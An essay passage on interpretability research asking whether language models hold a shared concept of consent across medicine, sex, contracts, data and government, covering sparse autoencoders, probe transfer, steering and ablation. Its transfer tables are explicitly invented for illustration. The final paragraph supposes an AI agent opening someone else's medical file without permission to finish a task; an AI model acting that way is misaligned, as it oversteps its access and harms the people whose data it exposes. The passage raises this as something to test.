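The common part keeps its full strength while the private parts shrink. But there are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum, and nothing identifies c as the common part. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by describing all words with the same set of about 2,000 directions. The clothing sense of "tie" could then share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", much as in the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. A transformer's activation on "consent" changes with the sentence, so researchers can compare the senses without separating them first.

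### Dictionaries and words with several senses

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries for GPT-2 small separate the different meanings of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts that contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" could mean outer space in one context and a gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each pair, they checked whether the same feature fired most strongly on the word in both contexts.

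Dictionaries for deeper layers distinguished meanings better, which suggests that meaning is resolved gradually across the model's layers. Larger dictionaries also did better, up to a point. Newer designs did worse overall than the older design with a sparsity penalty, even though they improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features.

This test counts two different meanings sharing the same strongest feature as an error, which is reasonable for "space". But if consent has a common core, the core feature could well be the strongest on both a surgical form and a contract, and a dictionary with that feature would score lower. If the core feature were only the second strongest, it would not affect the score.

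Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the training so that dictionaries separate meanings more cleanly. While the main dictionary learns to copy the model's activations, a much smaller one learns to copy the main dictionary's directions. The main dictionary pays a penalty for each direction d:

exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ is the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of d, and σ² controls how fast the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets less accurate. Directions that are easy to build from a few reusable parts therefore receive a larger penalty.

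In GPT-2 large, a dictionary trained the ordinary way had one feature for three uses of "let": making a suggestion ("Let's go"), changing the subject ("Let me now turn to") and allowing someone to do something. With the new training, each use had its own feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the method separated the baking and website senses of "cookies".

The method might split a "consent in medicine" feature into one for consent and one for medicine, which would expose a common core. But it could also mislead, since Levinson found that too heavy a penalty forces directions apart even when they have something real in common.

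The features for "immunity" in Claude 3 Sonnet are hard to interpret for a related reason. Templeton and colleagues found a group of legal and social features near the medical ones, and this group may reflect a common idea or only a common word. Testing the features on texts about exemption from prosecution that never mention "immunity" would help to decide which.

### Models' judgements about consent

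There is more evidence about what models say. Arbel gave eight of them a story from Sommers's experiments in which a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, calling a camera a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. The models answered in the roles of 202 fictional people, and each session saw only one version, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit the other. The ratings run from 1 to 7:

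| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| People: was there consent? | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Models: was there consent? | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| People: did the lie matter to the customer? | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| Models: did the lie matter to the customer? | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Like people, the models rated the lie about the points as mattering more to the customer but undermining consent less. Seven of the eight rated consent higher after that lie. However, the difference was only a third as large as in people, and the models rated consent much lower than people did in both versions. Arbel speculates that safety training may be the reason.

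Another of Arbel's experiments concerned a $2.99 fee mentioned only in the small print of a contract. All eight models gave their highest rating to whether a court would enforce the fee, a lower one to whether the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. Ordinary people's ratings followed the same order.

These results show that models can reproduce some fine distinctions in human judgements of consent, but not how they do it. Sommers published the reward-points story in 2020, so the models may have learned about the result in training, from the article or from discussions of it. Keeping the two versions in separate sessions stops a model from comparing them, but doesn't rule out this earlier exposure.

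Even with new stories, two models could give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one model starts with a rating of 6, subtracts 1 for a lie about the terms and 3 for a lie about the thing itself, and uses the same features to do this for surgery, sex and purchases. Another model subtracts the same amounts but uses separate features for each domain. No questionnaire would distinguish the two, but changing the features each model uses for surgery would, because it would also change the first model's judgements about purchases and leave the second's intact.

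Refusals are just as ambiguous. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) has a category for consent and autonomy that includes questions such as how a character can pressure a spouse into an open marriage. A model might refuse to answer because it represents pressure as undermining consent, or because the question resembles others it has learned to refuse.

### What each account predicts

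The possible accounts of consent make different predictions about a model's activations. The most useful ones concern stories in which someone gives or refuses consent but the word never appears:

| Account | Does a probe transfer between domains? | What distinguishes this account |
|---|---|---|
| Separate senses | No | Adding the word to the stories makes little difference |
| Only the shared word | No | Transfer appears once the stories use the word |
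| Family resemblance | Between some domains, and possibly all | Every feature is missing from at least one domain |
| Core plus local conditions | Between all domains, but less well than within one | At least one feature is active in all domains, alongside local ones |
| General idea of permission | Between all domains | The probe responds equally to permits and court orders |

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that models reuse a small set of features across different kinds of refusal, alongside a long tail of features specific to a style or domain. Consent could plausibly have the same structure, a common core with local additions, but its core would have to cover much more varied situations.

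### An illustrative test

Nobody has run the test described here, and all of its results are invented for illustration. The test covers consent in medicine, sex, contracts, personal data and government, in English, German and Chinese. For each domain in each language, native speakers write 400 pairs of short stories, 200 for training the probes and 200 for testing them. One story in each pair involves consent and the other does not, and neither uses the word "consent" or its usual translations.

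If one story said "yes" and the other said "no", counting words would be enough to tell them apart. A better pair has the same words in a different order:

- Mara said yes to the operation and her sister said no. The surgeon operated on Mara.
- Mara said no to the operation and her sister said yes. The surgeon operated on Mara.

In half of the pairs, the surgeon operates on the sister instead, so "Mara said yes" does not by itself show which story involves consent. To tell the stories apart, a model has to connect each answer with the person being operated on.

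The same plan works in other domains. Two neighbours answer a seller's offer, and the seller demands payment from one of them. Two adults respond to a man's advances, and he touches one of them. Two customers answer a company's request for their records, and the company shares one customer's. Two islands vote on joining a federation, which then taxes one of them. Other native speakers check the labels in each language, so that the labels don't simply reflect English speakers' judgements.

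The last sentence is the same in both stories of a pair, so the researchers average the activations over that sentence. Any difference must then come from what happened earlier. The probe direction for a domain is

w = average activation with consent − average activation without consent

and the score of a new story with activation h is w · h. The probe gets a pair right if the story with consent has the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Comparing the stories within a pair avoids having to choose a cutoff. As Reblitz-Richardson found with moral foundations, a direction can carry over to a new kind of text when its cutoff does not.

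### Two invented transfer tables

Each row in these tables is a probe trained in one domain, and each column is a domain in which the researchers test it. The numbers are percentages of English pairs that the probe gets right. In the first table, the model has a common core:

| Trained on | Medicine | Sex | Contracts | Data | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95 | 84 | 78 | 86 | 72 |
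| Sex | 85 | 94 | 76 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 77 | 75 | 96 | 79 | 74 |
| Data | 86 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 71 |
| Government | 73 | 71 | 75 | 72 | 92 |

In the second table, it does not:

| Trained on | Medicine | Sex | Contracts | Data | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 95 | 71 | 52 | 74 | 50 |
| Sex | 70 | 94 | 51 | 55 | 49 |
| Contracts | 51 | 50 | 96 | 54 | 66 |
| Data | 73 | 56 | 55 | 95 | 51 |
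| Government | 50 | 51 | 65 | 52 | 92 |

The scores within each domain are the same in both tables, so they can't show whether consent has a common core. With 200 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 43% and 57%. Every score in the first table is well above that range, including the 70% for a probe trained on sex and tested on government. In the second table, medicine has something in common with sex and with data, and contracts have something in common with government, but nothing connects all five domains.

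Averages would hide much of this. Without the scores within a domain, the first table averages 77% and the second 57%, so even the model without a core seems to do better than chance. The lowest scores are more informative, because a core should be present in every domain.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) includes tables of this kind for judgements about duty, consequences, character, justice and everyday morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on duty partly worked on character, but probes trained on everyday morality did little better than chance on justice and stayed confident when they were wrong.

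Xu and colleagues take the uneven transfer as evidence that the model has more than a single good-or-bad dimension. But their later checks showed that the probes partly relied on the wording of the benchmark's templates. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because the format has changed, even if the concept is the same. Using one story plan for all five domains of consent avoids that problem, but probes could then transfer because of the shared plan alone.

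The researchers would then test the English probes on the German and Chinese stories. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which extracted directions for more than 500 concepts, reports that concepts can transfer across languages. Suppose the English probe for medicine scores 88% on Chinese medicine and 51% on Chinese contracts. The model would have a concept of medical consent that works in both languages, but there would be no sign of a core common to medicine and contracts.

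The pattern of transfer might also differ between languages. Chinese *tongyi* covers both medical consent and the acceptance of a contract, while German *Einwilligung* covers consent to treatment but not contracts. If transfer between medicine and contracts occurred only in Chinese, vocabulary would seem to shape the model's concepts even in stories that avoid these words.

Other models would need their own probes. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) moved probes for moral reasoning between a Llama and a Qwen model, and the probes did no better than predictions that ignored the activations. This is only weak evidence that the two models represent morality differently, because the axes of separately trained models are arbitrary. Comparing the two models' transfer tables would be a fairer test.

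### How much the five directions have in common

The formula used for the moral foundations provides a second check. If the five probe directions have an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, then on average at least (1 + 4c)/5 of their squared length lies along the common direction. If the directions were all orthogonal, this share would be 0.20.

Suppose every pair of directions in the model with a core has a cosine similarity of about 0.40. The share is then (1 + 1.6)/5 = 0.52. In the other model, the similarity is 0.40 for medicine and sex, 0.45 for medicine and data, 0.35 for contracts and government, and zero for the remaining seven pairs. The average is 0.12 and the share is about 0.30, which is above 0.20 even though the directions for medicine and government have zero similarity.

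Family resemblance can produce an even more misleading figure. Imagine that consent involves five perpendicular features, A to E, which are equally strong where they occur:

- medicine: A, B, C
- sex: B, C, D
- contracts: C, D, E
- data: D, E, A
- government: E, A, B

Any two domains have one or two features in common, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 1/3 or 2/3. The average similarity is 0.5 and the share is 0.60. A core that made up half of the squared length of every direction would also give a share of 0.60. Probes could transfer between all five domains in both cases, but in the first case each feature is missing from two of the domains.

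Researchers can tell the two cases apart by removing features. Removing feature C would change how the model represents consent in medicine, sex and contracts, but not in data and government, while removing a core would change it in all five. They should remove both dictionary features and directions in the activations, because absorption can make a general feature seem absent from a domain where its direction is still present.

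### Controls

A probe that transfers everywhere might respond to something that usually accompanies consent. To find out, the researchers can write pairs that set the two against each other:

| Possible confusion | Present without consent | Absent despite consent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A patient praises the surgeon's plan but refuses the operation | A patient criticises the plan but accepts the operation |
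| Willingness | A patient wants the operation but has not yet given an answer | A reluctant patient decides to go ahead |
| Compliance | A prisoner holds out an arm because a guard orders it | A patient agrees to an operation but ignores the instruction to fast |
| Moral tone | A kind surgeon operates on someone who refused | A rude, greedy surgeon operates on someone who agreed |
| General permission | A court authorises treatment that the patient refuses | A patient agrees, but the hospital forbids the operation |
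| Saying yes | A patient says yes when asked if it is raining, and the surgeon operates | A patient says no when asked if they object |

A consent probe should give higher scores to the stories in the last column. If it favours the middle column in one row, it is probably detecting that row's property instead. Willingness is an exception because, if consent is a state of mind, a patient who silently wants the operation may already have consented. A high score for that story could therefore indicate what kind of core the model has.

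The rows on moral tone and general permission matter most because consent usually makes an act acceptable, so a consent probe might just be picking up a direction for acceptability. Models do seem to have such directions. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) independently varied whether a moral question was about a rule or about consequences, and whether the right answer permitted the act. In a Qwen model, the direction for the answer correlated at 0.86 with whether the act was permissible and at only 0.02 with the style of the question.

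The controls also need new wording. Shi's probe for question style was right on every question from the original benchmarks but on only 19 of 32 newly written ones, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A simple keyword search got 24 right. Some stories in the consent test should therefore show agreement through a nod, a signature or an outstretched arm, without an answer in words.

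### Changing the model's judgement

To test whether the model uses what the probes detect, the researchers find the common direction from medicine, sex, contracts and government, leaving out personal data. They then take a story in which Omar refuses to share his records and the company shares them anyway, and add the direction to the activations on the last sentence. Yu and colleagues built each of their vectors from the same moral foundation they then tested. This direction comes from domains other than personal data, so success would be better evidence of a common core.

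The researchers ask whether the company was entitled to share the records and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Suppose this rises from −2.0 to 0.5. If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 62%. When researchers ask whether the company wronged Omar, "yes" should become less likely, which would rule out a general tendency to agree. Answers about whether the records were accurate, whether the company is profitable and whether Omar is pleased should not change. The model's judgement of a company that publishes its own accounts should also stay the same, because publishing them needs no customer's consent. Subtracting the direction from a story in which Omar agrees should have the reverse effect.

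Any large change to the activations can change the model's answer, so the researchers need to compare the effect of the common direction with the effects of many random directions of the same length. In Shi's experiments, adding the direction for question style shifted the same kind of log ratio by 1.7 on average, but two random directions shifted it by 0.8 and 0.6. An effect on consent would have to be well outside the range that random directions produce.

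The researchers should also weaken the common part and check whether the model becomes worse at distinguishing agreement from refusal in all five domains. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared ways to suppress a concept without disturbing others. Their method multiplies each unit's activation x by

1 − π(x)

where π(x) is the estimated probability that an activation of that size came from the target concept. Values typical of the concept shrink, and most others survive. This was more precise on dictionary features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, whereas switching units off completely was more precise on features in only 19. For consent, the measure of precision would be the loss of accuracy on consent minus the average loss on unrelated judgements.

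### What a positive result would leave open

If the invented model with a core passed all these tests, it would distinguish agreement from refusal in a similar way across five domains and use that distinction to judge what is permissible. It might still understand consent poorly, because the stories vary whether someone agrees but not whether the agreement is valid. The model could therefore treat a yes under threat like any other yes. Testing this would take more pairs of stories in which the person always agrees and the only difference is a threat, a lie or the person's competence.

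The result also would not show that the model's core of consent is the right one. Models learn from texts by people who often count agreement as consent even when it is based on a lie, while many philosophers and lawyers do not. The labels also depend on a choice about what consent is. Stories with spoken answers suit the view that consent is an act, and a probe trained on them could miss consent as a state of mind. An experiment can show which view fits the model better, but it can't settle which one a hospital or court should use.

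A core that affects the model's judgements might not affect its conduct. Similarly, the edit that made Claude call a Spanish passage French did not stop it from continuing in Spanish. An AI agent could judge that a company wronged Omar, then open someone else's medical file without asking because the file would help it finish a task. To test conduct, researchers could give the agent such a task, weaken the consent direction while it works, and see whether it becomes less likely to ask before opening the file.
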